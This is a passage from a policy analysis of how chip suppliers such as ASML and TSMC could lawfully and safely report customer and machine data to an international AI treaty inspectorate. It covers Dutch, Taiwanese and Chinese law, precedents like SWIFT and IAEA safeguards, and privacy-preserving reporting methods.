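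The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 makes it unlawful to disclose a trade secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement, unless EU or national law requires or allows the disclosure. The Netherlands could therefore pass a law requiring ASML to report specified facts to a Dutch authority, which would forward them. Dutch chemical companies already report to their government in this way under the treaty banning chemical weapons.

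Taiwan's rules are stricter. Lee and Li's *Amendments to the National Security Act* explains that since 2022 anyone who infringes the trade secrets of a "national core critical technology" for a foreign country or an organisation it controls can go to prison for up to 12 years. The law covers friendly countries as well as China. By February 2026, the government's list of protected technologies had grown from 22 items to 42, according to Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026*.

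The offence concerns secrets obtained or passed on improperly. TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022) lists theft, fraud, coercion and unauthorised copying. TSMC could probably report its own wafer counts lawfully, but an engineer who copied a process file for inspectors would run a serious risk of prosecution. TSMC would still want written approval from the government first, because prosecutors might treat an inspectorate dominated by the United States and China as a foreign-controlled organisation.

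### Chinese data and supply-chain rules

Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. The 2021 text is still current, according to NPC Observer's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021). Fines reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases, and the authorities can suspend the business. The article leaves unclear whether an AI inspectorate would count as a law enforcement body, but a cautious company would assume it would.

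The wording of Article 36 doesn't cover ASML's copies in the Netherlands, because they are not stored in China. But new uploads from Chinese fabs could be restricted under a separate article, which limits exports of "important data" and carries fines of up to 10 million yuan. A regulator could decide that an advanced chip plant's logs belong in that category.

Article 13 of the supply-chain security regulations that China introduced in April 2026 covers the collection of supply-chain information in China. In *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun summarises the article as a ban on unauthorised investigations, but the firm's own translation covers only collection that breaks some other Chinese rule. In *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), the American law firm Debevoise also reads the article as restating existing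 prohibitions, and expects it to cover unapproved supply-chain audits but probably not ordinary questions between business partners. Article 14 lets China investigate and retaliate against international organisations that harm its supply chains, which could include an inspectorate China had not joined.

The second set lets China's justice ministry declare a foreign demand for information unlawful, after which nobody may help carry it out. The ministry has used this power twice. In May it acted against a European Commission investigation into Nuctech, a maker of security scanners (Roberts, Zhang and Ke, 2026, *New rules on supply chain security and measures to counter extraterritorial jurisdiction*). In August it acted against parts of a Commission investigation into the retailer JD.com. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* notes that the August announcement doesn't specify which requests are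 unlawful, and that it may also affect suppliers and customers whom the EU asks for information. Chinese organisations can apply for an exemption, but no public case shows how that works.

These rules would be a much smaller obstacle if China joined the agreement. Article 36 requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has accepted, so an AI treaty could create an approved channel. If China did not join, inspectors would have to rely mostly on records already held outside China.

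### What chip firms told Washington in 2021

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chip firms at home and abroad for supply-chain data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Request for Public Comments* (2021) asked each firm to name its three largest customers for the products with the longest backlogs and give each customer's share of sales. It also asked about inventories, places of manufacture and delivery times. Firms could put their secrets in a confidential version if they also filed a public one.

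Replying was voluntary, but US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said firms that refused would "leave me no choice" but to compel them. Caixin's *TSMC Weighs Response to US Call for Supply Chain Disclosures* (2021) reports that some of TSMC's Taiwanese investors asked a court to stop the company from sending trade secrets to the United States. Taiwan News reports that Taiwan's economy minister tried to calm the dispute by stressing that the request was voluntary.

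People in China feared that Washington would use the data for sanctions, the South China Morning Post reported in *Semiconductor giant TSMC’s decision to cooperate with Washington’s chip data request*. Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office said that compliance would harm Taiwan's industry, according to Global Times' *TSMC must not compromise to US government’s order* (2021). Che writes in *Chinese media continues tirade against Taipei* that state media accused Washington of "extorting data", although China's foreign and commerce ministries had not commented on TSMC's reply.

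TSMC filed three documents shortly before the November deadline. Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021) describes the public one, which gave different chip types' shares of TSMC's output and revenue but left out customer names, inventories and bottlenecks. TSMC said the other two, which were confidential, contained no customer-specific information either, but outsiders could not check this.

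Analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC’s compliance* saw little threat to China in the filing. One of them, Gary Ng of the investment bank Natixis, worried more about what would happen if Washington began asking for sensitive data regularly, as an inspectorate would need to do.

More than 150 companies eventually replied, including nearly every major chip producer. The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) gave medians and general findings. For example, buyers' median stock of the hardest-to-get chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. The department also identified the types of chip in shortest supply and said it was following up with firms that had given it less information than their peers had.

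This was enough to diagnose a shortage, which affects many firms at once. But a treaty violation may involve only one customer, whose unusual orders would hardly change a median. The firms also had little reason to lie about a shortage that hurt most of them, so the exercise doesn't show how honestly they would reply if their answers could incriminate a good customer.

### Searching SWIFT's payment records

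American access to SWIFT's payment messages began with much less public notice. SWIFT kept a copy of its messages at a data centre in Virginia, so after the attacks of September 2001 the US Treasury could demand them by subpoena. SWIFT delivered records in bulk but obtained conditions on their use. Treasury analysts could search only for people linked to terrorism, SWIFT's representatives could watch searches and stop them, and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton audited the system.

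The New York Times and other newspapers exposed the programme in June 2006. That September, Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian data protection law. SWIFT later reorganised its data centres so that messages within Europe no longer went to Virginia, and the US government then needed Europe's consent to obtain them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010. A revised one entered into force on 1 August 2010, according to the European Commission (2022).

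Under the revised agreement, each American request for data goes through several checks:

1. The Treasury sends its request to SWIFT and a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency.
2. Europol checks that the Treasury has justified the request and made it as narrow as possible.
3. SWIFT supplies the data, still in bulk.
4. An analyst who wants to search the data must first give evidence that the person concerned has a link to terrorism.
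5. Overseers, some of them appointed by SWIFT and at least one by the EU, can question or block a search while it is under way.

EU and US officials also review the arrangement together at intervals. The EU's side of the review includes data protection specialists.

The first independent inspection, reported in March 2011 by the data protection body that supervised Europol, found that the American requests were too vague for Europol to judge whether they met the agreement's conditions. Europol had approved them anyway, partly on the basis of information that American officials gave it orally, which the inspectors could not examine. Europol also had an interest in the programme's success, because European police received leads from it.

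Later reviews were more favourable. According to a European Parliament summary, the Commission was satisfied with the safeguards after the fourth review, which covered the 22 months to December 2015. After the sixth, it was "broadly" satisfied. Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement* adds that the programme produced more than 58,000 leads for EU countries between 2019 and 2021. The Commission drew on information from the Treasury and Europol, the two bodies whose conduct it was reviewing.

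In 2013, press reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, said that the National Security Agency had also been collecting SWIFT data outside the agreement. The European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the European Commission said it had found no evidence of a breach. No reporting agreement can stop a government from stealing the same data by other means. An AI inspectorate could improve on SWIFT's arrangement by leaving the records with the firm and searching them there, since overseers can control a search much more easily than a copy that has left the firm.

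### How nuclear and chemical inspectorates keep secrets

The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) must both ask for no more information than they need. Their rules differ mainly in how they limit what reaches headquarters.

A state with an IAEA safeguards agreement can keep particularly sensitive plant designs on its own premises, as long as inspectors can return to look at them. Under the Additional Protocol, it can also arrange "managed access", for example by covering equipment that inspectors don't need to see. The same approach would suit a chip plant, where inspectors could count lithography machines without seeing the settings on the machines' screens.

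The OPCW lets states report some commercial chemicals in ranges. A plant that made 150 tonnes of certain chemicals would declare only that it had made between 30 and 200 tonnes. The OPCW also classifies confidential information at three levels and has a commission to settle disputes about breaches. Its director-general can discipline staff who leak and waive their legal immunity in serious cases. But the treaty exempts the organisation from liability for what its staff leak, so a company whose secrets got out might have nobody to claim compensation from.

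Both the IAEA and the OPCW have had leaks. Journalists often obtain the IAEA's restricted reports on Iran within hours, and in 2016 the Associated Press published details of Iran's confidential long-term enrichment plan. In 2019, internal OPCW documents about an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public. An OPCW inquiry concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their confidentiality obligations. These leaks mainly exposed findings and government plans, not companies' trade secrets.

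In 2022, The Wall Street Journal reported a more damaging case, in which Iran obtained confidential IAEA documents in the early 2000s and used them to prepare cover stories for inspectors. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could use supplier files the same way without having to steal them.

### Totals and ranges

The simplest way to protect customers is to report totals without names. Inspectors would need only totals to compare memory shipments with finished accelerators.

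Industry totals protect firms' secrets less when there are few suppliers. Suppose the inspectorate publishes a total of 100,000 advanced wafers, and TSMC made 90,000 of them, its nearest rival 7,000 and everyone else 3,000. The rival can subtract its own 7,000 and estimate TSMC's output at 93,000, only about 3 per cent too high. Statistical offices often withhold such totals for this reason. Publishing ranges would protect the firms better, but a range of 500,000 to 600,000 accelerators could leave 100,000 of them unaccounted for.

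Cheating could also go unnoticed in an accurate total. TSMC's wafers for Sophgo, worth roughly $500 million in all, would be only about 3 per cent of the revenue Caixin gives for TSMC in a single quarter of 2021, so nobody would have noticed them without a breakdown by customer.

### Yes-or-no answers

Inspectors could instead ask a firm narrow questions, such as whether it has serviced an immersion machine at a certain address since January. Similarly, when the OPCW tests samples at a chemical plant, it can set its instruments to report only whether chemicals on an agreed list are present, so inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes.

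A series of yes-or-no questions can reveal a secret. Each well-chosen question halves the range of possible answers, so ten questions about order volume would narrow a figure below one million to a range of about 1,000, and 20 would give it exactly. The agreement would therefore need to limit the number of related questions. The firm also learns from the questions whom the inspectors suspect, and somebody there might warn the customer.

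A cryptographic method called private set intersection avoids that second problem for exact identifiers. Inspectors could learn which serial numbers on their list appear in Nvidia's sales file without seeing the rest of the file or showing Nvidia the list. The method is much less useful for company names, because a buyer can trade under a new name.

A firm can mislead inspectors even when it answers honestly. If inspectors had asked TSMC in early 2024 whether it was making AI dies for Huawei, it would presumably have said no in good faith. Inspectors would have needed to ask which Chinese customers had ordered very large dies, and TSMC could only have answered by naming those customers.

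### Sealed records

A firm could also deposit complete but encrypted records, which inspectors would open only after a challenge. In 2019, Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a similar escrow for nuclear declarations. A state would commit to a full account of its weapons and reveal it step by step.

Sealing hides everything until someone opens a file, so the rules for opening are crucial. If a challenge needed China's consent, files about Chinese customers might stay closed for good. Random openings would avoid an accusation and keep the inspectors' suspicions private. The chance of opening at least one false file is roughly:

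chance = 1 − (1 − share of files opened)ⁿ, where n is the number of false files

Suppose a firm has 1,000 customer files and ten are false. Inspectors who open 50 have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one false file, and they would need to open about 260 for a 95 per cent chance. That would expose about a quarter of the firm's customers, almost all of them innocent. Inspectors could do better by opening more of the files on large dies and new customers, which are the most likely to matter.

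They would also have to recognise a false file when they saw it, and Sophgo's would have looked normal.

### A trusted auditor

An auditor could read all the records at the firm and tell the inspectorate only about discrepancies, so customers' names would stay out of the inspectorate's files unless something was wrong. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, an auditor's review can find a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

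The main risk is that the auditor is incompetent, dishonest or under somebody's influence. A firm that chooses and pays its own auditor may get a lenient one, so the inspectorate should appoint the auditors and change them from time to time. The auditor's nationality also matters, because a US court or agency can order an American auditor to hand over its notes, much as the Treasury obtained data that SWIFT held in Virginia.

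China has let foreigners inspect sensitive company papers before. In 2022, after years of refusal, it agreed to let the US accounting regulator examine the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York, and the regulator sent staff to Hong Kong to do so. Without a deal, the companies faced expulsion from American stock exchanges, which could have cost investors a lot.

A secure computer could do part of the auditor's work. Scher and Thiergart describe hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data. Their intended use is testing AI models, but several firms could also load their sales files into such a machine and receive only a list of mismatches. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state.

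### Cryptographic commitments

None of these methods stops a firm from rewriting its records before anyone looks. A cryptographic commitment does. The firm combines a record with a long random number and runs them through a hash function, which produces a short string called a digest:

digest = hash(record, random number)

The firm gives the inspectorate the digest and keeps the record and the random number. If inspectors later ask for the record, the firm hands over both, and they recalculate the digest. If the firm had changed even one character, the digests wouldn't match. Without the random number, anyone could hash every plausible order size and see which one matched.

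A firm can send one digest covering all its chips instead of a separate digest for each. To do this, it hashes the digests together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. If the tree covers a million sales, the firm can open one sale by revealing that record, its random number and only 20 other digests.

Another kind, the Pedersen commitment, lets inspectors check totals without seeing the entries:

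commitment = gˣ × hʳ (mod p)

Here x is the secret quantity, r is a random number, and g, h and the large prime p are public. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their quantities. If TSMC made 12,000, 8,000 and 5,000 wafers for three customers, it could commit to each figure separately and open only the total of 25,000. A memory maker and a packaging firm could use the same method to check that the packaging firm had received what the memory maker had shipped, without revealing either figure.

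A dishonest firm could cancel out 3,000 secret wafers by adding a false entry of minus 3,000. Firms would therefore also have to supply a range proof, which shows mathematically that an entry is not negative. A large quantum computer could eventually let a firm pass off a false figure as the one in an old Pedersen commitment, so commitments based on a hash function would be safer when they must last for decades.

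Commitments cannot show that the original record was true or complete. A foundry could commit to a false customer name or leave out an order. Inspectors could make omissions riskier by requiring the buyer to commit separately to the same transaction. If both left the sale out, inspectors could discover it only by finding the chips or hearing from someone who knew about it.

Combining commitments with an auditor looks the most practical for routine use. Firms would commit to their records every quarter, and an auditor would open a sample on their premises and check it against bank records and customs papers. Firms could give the addresses of lithography machines directly to the inspectorate, because there are few machines and their addresses reveal much less than an order book. For a chip plant in China, even this arrangement would need Beijing's approval.

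## What would the Netherlands and ASML risk by informing an inspectorate?

Baazil and Koc (2025) write in *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world") that ASML once offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears" in China. The two journalists had covered the company for Bloomberg.

ASML denied this in its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (20 November 2025), which calls any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading". ASML said it had told the authors in writing before publication that statements in the book were highly inaccurate and damaging to its reputation.

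Outsiders can't settle who is right. Baazil and Koc spoke to more than a hundred people in the governments and companies involved, almost all of them anonymously, and say that none of their important revelations rests on one side's word alone. ASML did not cooperate with the book, and it would have a strong reason to deny such an offer whether or not it had made one. An American official might also have misunderstood an executive who argued that ASML's presence in China kept its machines under some control, as Fouquet now does in public, and taken the argument as an offer.

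ASML also denied that it had willingly broken any agreement with the Dutch or American governments. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the two governments had secretly agreed in 2023 to limit ASML's deliveries of immersion DUV machines to China, but that the Dutch government then permitted more shipments. If so, American officials could feel cheated even though ASML had permission for every shipment.

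The allegation hurt ASML's image. Digitimes' *ASML hit by explosive spy allegations, testing limits of semiconductor neutrality* describes an unprecedented wave of scrutiny. Commercial damage is harder to find. China's share of ASML's sales has fallen since the book appeared, but Caixin's *ASML Warns Two-Year China Sales Surge Is Coming to an End* (2025) shows that the company had predicted a significant fall a month earlier. Still, a Chinese fab manager could decide without proof to watch ASML's engineers more closely or restrict what they take out of the building.

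### What China could do

ASML has a lot of business to lose in China. It expects 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from there, a smaller share than in 2025, when DUV-related exports to China alone brought in about a third of its revenue, The Economist reports. In November 2025, the head of ASML China, Shen Bo, called the country "crucial" to the company's global growth (China Daily, *China crucial to ASML's global growth, executive says*, 2025).

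ASML could survive the loss of the Chinese market. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reports that ASML sold €11.7 billion worth of goods and services in the third quarter of 2026 and made a net profit of €5 billion. If a fifth of those sales were to China, ASML would have lost about €2.3 billion in sales without them, and would still have made a profit of more than €2.5 billion that quarter even if its costs had stayed the same.

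A boycott would also hurt China, which still relies on ASML's machines and expertise. Clingendael, a Dutch foreign-policy institute, argues that this reliance gives the Netherlands some leverage. China would therefore probably prefer a punishment that hurt it less, such as delaying materials that Dutch factories need. In July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its licence rules for advanced DUV machines, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It cited national security and did not mention the Dutch rules. ASML's machines also contain magnets made with rare earths, most of which China refines. In June 2025, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, urged his country to reduce its reliance on Chinese raw materials and warned that Beijing was using economic leverage for geopolitical gain, Digitimes reports.

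But China does not always retaliate forcefully. When the Netherlands extended its controls to two more DUV models in September 2024, China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied" and blamed American coercion, according to the South China Morning Post's *China blames US ‘coercion’ for new Dutch export controls*.

### The Nexperia dispute

China reacted much more strongly in 2025, when the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, a Nijmegen-based company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers.

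| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Washington puts Wingtech on its Entity List |
| June 2025 | US officials tell the Dutch foreign ministry that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive will almost certainly have to go |
| 30 September 2025 | The Dutch economics minister takes the power to block major decisions at Nexperia |
| 4 October 2025 | China bans exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations |
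| 7 October 2025 | An Amsterdam court suspends the chief executive |
| Late October 2025 | Carmakers run short of chips, and Honda stops a plant in Mexico |
| 19 November 2025 | After two days of talks in Beijing, the Dutch minister suspends his order |
| May 2026 | Wingtech announces a lawsuit against Nexperia and three executives |

China responded within four days, and the worst effects fell on companies that had no part in the dispute. Nexperia sent about 70 per cent of the chips it made in Europe to China for packaging, so the ban soon threatened car production on three continents. This gave other governments a reason to press The Hague for a settlement. The Dutch minister gave way after seven weeks. On the day he did so, China's commerce ministry was still blaming the Dutch for the supply chain chaos, according to GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson answers questions from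 journalists* (2025).

The American message of June 2025 was confidential, but court documents revealed it a few months later (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). The state-owned People's Daily called the Dutch intervention "robbery in legal disguise". A report from ASML to an inspectorate could also become public through court documents if a customer sued, and China might then treat the report as part of an American plan.

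Wingtech's lawsuit relies on China's anti-foreign sanctions law. It seeks full control of Nexperia and 8 billion yuan (about $1.18 billion) in compensation, according to ABS News Service's *Dutch Trade Minister to Visit China Amid ASML Export Curbs* (2026). Wingtech sued the executives personally under Chinese law even though a Dutch court ruling supported them.

Nexperia is a worst case in some respects. Taking control of a Chinese-owned company provokes China far more than reporting the addresses of some machines would. China could also stop Nexperia's chips at its own border, whereas ASML assembles its most advanced machines in the Netherlands. During the dispute, ASML's chief executive said the tension had not hit the company (The Standard, *ASML CEO says Dutch-China tension has not hit chip-gear maker*, 2025). China may have spared ASML because it needs the company's machines.

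### What the United States could do

The US government can pressure ASML through its American parts, its American staff and US export law. Baazil and Koc describe a White House meeting in July 2019 at which Donald Trump's team warned the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, not to let an EUV machine go to China. They told him that if he allowed it, they would cut off light-source components that Cymer makes in San Diego, and EUV production would stop.

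The United States has also claimed authority over machines with hardly any American content. Its rules normally cover a foreign product if at least 25 per cent of it is American. Van der Lugt explains in *ASML deserved better* that Washington reduced this threshold to zero for some ASML machines in 2023 because the Dutch controls did not go as far as it wanted.

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would go further. Members of Congress introduced the bill in April 2026, according to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*. It would ban selling immersion DUV machines to China and servicing those already there, and it would press allies to align their export controls with American ones or face US restrictions. The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+.

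The scope of "servicing" matters a great deal to an inspectorate. The word could cover everything from replacing a lens to reading an error log at ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven. A ban that broad would cut off much of ASML's information about its older machines. Congress could avoid this by exempting visits and data transfers that only confirm where a machine is and whether it is running.

Dutch politicians have publicly opposed the bill. On 26 November, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that it went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", though the cabinet was also preparing for the bill to pass. Members of parliament then wrote to Congress. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that they argued Washington risks undermining the technological advantage it wants to protect.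 The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the restrictions "extremely unwise" while visiting President Macron in Paris.

By early December, the bill's supporters had tied it to the annual defence bill, which Congress hopes to pass before the end of the year. But Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (8 December 2026). Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week for two days of talks. Gallego still expects enough support for further limits on chip technology for China, so a delay would not remove the threat.

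Informing an inspectorate could make this pressure worse. If Washington received ASML's full customer list, it could use it to decide whom to cut off next. Even a partial disclosure can lead to calls for new controls, as an example from Van der Lugt shows. After Nieuwsuur reported that ASML had supplied parts to a subsidiary of CETC, a Chinese state-owned defence group, an analyst suggested broad restrictions on parts. Van der Lugt objects that the programme never established which parts they were or what machines they were for. An inspectorate would have those details, but a member of Congress who wanted a ban might push for one before seeing them.

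### Volunteering or obeying

ASML has already faced a choice about whether to volunteer information. In November 2024, the US House committee on China asked it to provide, by 1 December, a list of its 30 most important Chinese customers and details of all the equipment it had delivered to China. The committee sent similar requests to Applied Materials, KLA and Tokyo Electron. It did not legally compel ASML to answer, but ASML had 8,000 employees in the United States. According to IO+'s *European interests in chip industry further pressured by U.S. Congress's demands* (2024), the Dutch trade ministry said it was up to ASML to decide what it could share.

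That answer left ASML with all the blame, because Chinese customers could accuse it of choosing to inform on them if it replied, and Congress could accuse it of choosing to protect those customers if it refused. A legal duty would take the choice away from ASML, but how much protection it gave would depend on who had agreed to it.

| | ASML volunteers | Only Dutch law requires reports | A treaty with China and the US requires reports |
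|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose to report? | ASML | The Dutch government | All the parties, including China |
| Can a competitor attract customers by staying silent? | Yes | Yes, if it is outside the Netherlands | Not lawfully, if its country is a party |
| Could China object in principle? | Yes | Yes | Not to reports it had agreed to |
| Who is the likely target of retaliation? | ASML and its staff | The Netherlands, ASML and its staff | Anyone, but the retaliation would have to be disguised |

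Moving from Dutch law to a treaty would protect ASML much more than moving from voluntary reporting to a duty under Dutch law. The Nexperia executives' experience suggests that a duty in one country is a poor defence in another. A treaty would also require the same reports from Nikon, and from Chinese toolmakers about their own customers, so ASML would no longer look like the only informant.

Disguised retaliation would remain a problem. China could hold up a shipment of magnets for a safety check, and Washington could refuse an export licence on national security grounds, without either mentioning the inspectorate. The treaty could let a supplier complain to a panel, which would compare how officials had treated the supplier before and after it reported to the inspectorate. This might discourage crude retaliation, but the panel would find it hard to prove why a single licence took six months.

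The European Union could offer some protection through its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows trade measures against a country that tries to force a policy on a member state. The Dutch politician Laurens Dassen proposed using it against the American pressure in 2024. IO+ notes a debate over whether the law applies to ASML's case, which mixes security and economic interests. It would probably be easier to use if a country punished the Netherlands or ASML for filing reports that the country had accepted in a treaty.

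A duty to report protects ASML better when it files routine reports than when it passes on tips. If ASML must list every machine each quarter, no customer can take its own entry as an accusation. But if ASML must report anything "suspicious", someone at the company has to decide that a customer's conduct is suspicious, and the customer will blame that person. Drafters could replace some of these judgements with fixed triggers. For example, ASML might have to report any EUV machine that has been out of contact for three days, any change of owner it learns about, and any customer that refuses an engineer access.

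### Protecting employees

ASML's engineers in China would be in the most danger. China's counter-espionage law, widened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security and interests, and officials have a lot of freedom to decide what qualifies. In March 2023, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for clients, and detained five Chinese employees, who were held until 2025. The same month, China detained an employee of the Japanese drug company Astellas, and a court later sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for espionage.

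Dutch law can do little to protect an engineer whom police detain or question in China. The whistleblower protection in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would help more, provided China wrote it into its own law. China would have to state in advance that collecting and sending the agreed data is neither espionage nor a breach of state secrets. Otherwise the engineer would have to rely on a diplomatic promise that the local police might not know about.

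ASML could also keep its Chinese staff out of the reporting. Employees in Veldhoven could compile the reports from service records already there, leave out engineers' names and sign the reports themselves. This would make it harder to accuse one engineer of choosing to inform, although the customer would still know who had visited a machine. Senior staff who signed would have to think carefully before travelling to China. Companies already have to consider such risks, and Clingendael's *How Dutch companies deal with economic security* (2025) includes the physical safety of employees among them.

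ASML should assume that China could find out what it had reported. CKN's *Beyond Borders* (2026), which summarizes a study of Chinese interference in Dutch industry, rates the risk to the semiconductor sector as very high and lists cyber espionage and legal pressure among the methods. Baazil and Koc mention a Chinese employee who was caught stealing confidential data at ASML's headquarters and then went to work for Huawei. The study recommends a secure platform on which companies and the Dutch government could share intelligence, but a single store of reports about Chinese factories would be an attractive target.

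### A reason to see less

A company that must report what it knows may choose to learn less. ASML could stop asking what a production line makes, shorten its visit reports or accept a weaker data connection without complaint. European export law already creates a mild incentive of this kind. An exporter must notify the authorities if it is aware that certain unlisted goods are intended for a military or weapons use, so one that never finds out has nothing to report. American guidance tells exporters not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them.

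A simple model shows why fines alone might not solve the problem. Suppose a supplier that looks closely will discover a customer's violation and have to report it. Looking is then in its financial interest only if:

chance that someone else exposes the violation × fine for overlooking it > business lost by reporting it

If reporting would cost the supplier €300 million in business and inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of finding the violation some other way, the fine for staying silent would have to exceed €3 billion to make reporting worthwhile, three times the potential penalty for TSMC over the Sophgo dies. If inspectors had an even chance of finding it, a fine of just over €600 million would be enough. A reporting duty that binds every supplier would also reduce the business lost, because the customer could not simply move to a competitor that kept quiet.

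Requiring suppliers to keep specific records would be easier than punishing them for what they failed to notice. The agreement could require ASML to record each machine's address, owner, connection status and date of last service, whatever it thinks of the customer. An auditor could check that these records exist without proving that anyone had deliberately ignored warning signs. If a fab refused a data connection, ASML would record the machine as unconnected, and the inspectorate could ask the fab why.

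## How could Taiwan inform a body it cannot join?

Taiwan probably could not sign an AI treaty and report under it as the Netherlands could, even though TSMC makes most of the world's AI processors in Taiwan. China claims the island, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Its government, which still calls itself the Republic of China, ruled the mainland until it lost a civil war in 1949. It held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971, and nearly every UN organisation has kept it out since.

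### Resolution 2758

On 25 October 1971, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758. It recognised the envoys of the People's Republic as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations" and expelled those of Chiang Kai-shek, then Taiwan's president.

China's foreign ministry argues in *China’s Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025) that this vote resolved "once and for all" the representation of the whole of China, including Taiwan. Taiwan's foreign ministry replied a day later that the Assembly had only expelled Chiang's representatives, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan refutes China's position paper on U.N. resolution 2758* (2025). The Taiwanese ministry added that the resolution neither makes Taiwan part of China nor gives Beijing the right to represent it, Taipei Times (2025) reports.

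Taipei has the better argument about the resolution's text, which never mentions Taiwan. Chinese leaders seem to have noticed this at the time. Drun and Glaser (2022) quote Premier Zhou Enlai's remark that if the resolution passed, "the status of Taiwan is not yet decided". They wrote for the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank that is not entirely neutral on the subject. Its later report, *Exposing the PRC's Distortion of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758*, acknowledges funding from Taiwan's foreign ministry.

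Taiwan has not got into UN bodies despite having a good case, because few members want to quarrel with China. It attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016 but has not been invited since. An AI inspectorate would need China as a member from the start, so China could make Taiwan's exclusion a condition of joining.

Taiwan has the same difficulty with weapons treaties. Carnegie Endowment (2012) explains that it cannot join the nuclear, biological or chemical weapons treaties because it is not a UN member. However, President Obama told Congress that the United States still regards Taiwan as bound by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Taipei ratified in 1970, before it lost its UN seat (U.S. House of Representatives' *Text of a Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* (2014)). Nautilus Institute's *A Black Hole in the Global Nonproliferation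 Regime* adds that Taiwan's status limits the intelligence it gets from other countries and international agencies.

### How the IAEA inspects in Taiwan

IAEA inspectors have nevertheless worked in Taiwan for more than 50 years. They do so under a three-way agreement with the United States, known by its document number, INFCIRC/158. The parties signed it on 6 December 1971, six weeks after the UN vote and shortly before the IAEA's board excluded Taipei. Under IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), information flows as follows:

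1. Taiwan and the United States jointly notify the IAEA of American nuclear material or equipment, normally within two weeks of its arrival in Taiwan. They give the quantity, the dates, the sender and the recipient.
2. Within 30 days, the IAEA either adds the items to its inventory for Taiwan or explains that it cannot safeguard them.
3. Taiwan reports directly to the IAEA on any plutonium its reactors produce, and the IAEA can check the figures.
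4. The IAEA sends its inventories to both governments at least once a year.

The United States also acts as a backup inspector. It suspends its own right to inspect items while they are on the IAEA's inventory for Taiwan. If the IAEA can no longer safeguard an item, the United States regains that right, and the IAEA may give it the information needed to exercise it. Any party can end the agreement with six months' notice, although safeguards on plutonium already produced would continue.

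At first it was unclear whether the IAEA would use the agreement. Romania had proposed Taipei's exclusion. In April 1972, a Romanian diplomat in Vienna reported that the IAEA was under American pressure and willing to inspect "in a tacit manner" while keeping Beijing informed (Aninoiu (1972), in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu*). Inspectors went to Taiwan that October. The Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) considered the visit a violation of the board's decision, but the IAEA's lawyers held that the agreements were still valid.

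When Canada, which was supplying Taiwan with a reactor, sought Beijing's tacit approval for inspections, Chinese officials also objected, refusing to accept any contact between the IAEA and Taiwan (Aninoiu (1972), in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu*). But China had not yet taken up its place in the IAEA, so it could not object as a member. The inspections continued after it joined in 1984.

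The IAEA avoids the question of Taiwan's status with a footnote. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote. The next footnote is a disclaimer that the IAEA's wording expresses no opinion on any territory's legal status.

Taipei cooperates with the IAEA anyway, and has kept a nuclear expert at its office in Austria since 1995 to deal with the agency, according to *IAEA* (2025) by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission. Safeguards work in Taiwan took 108 person-days in the year to June 2025, according to the log in the commission's *Nuclear Safeguards Implementation in Taiwan*. That total includes technical maintenance and what appear to be six unannounced inspections.

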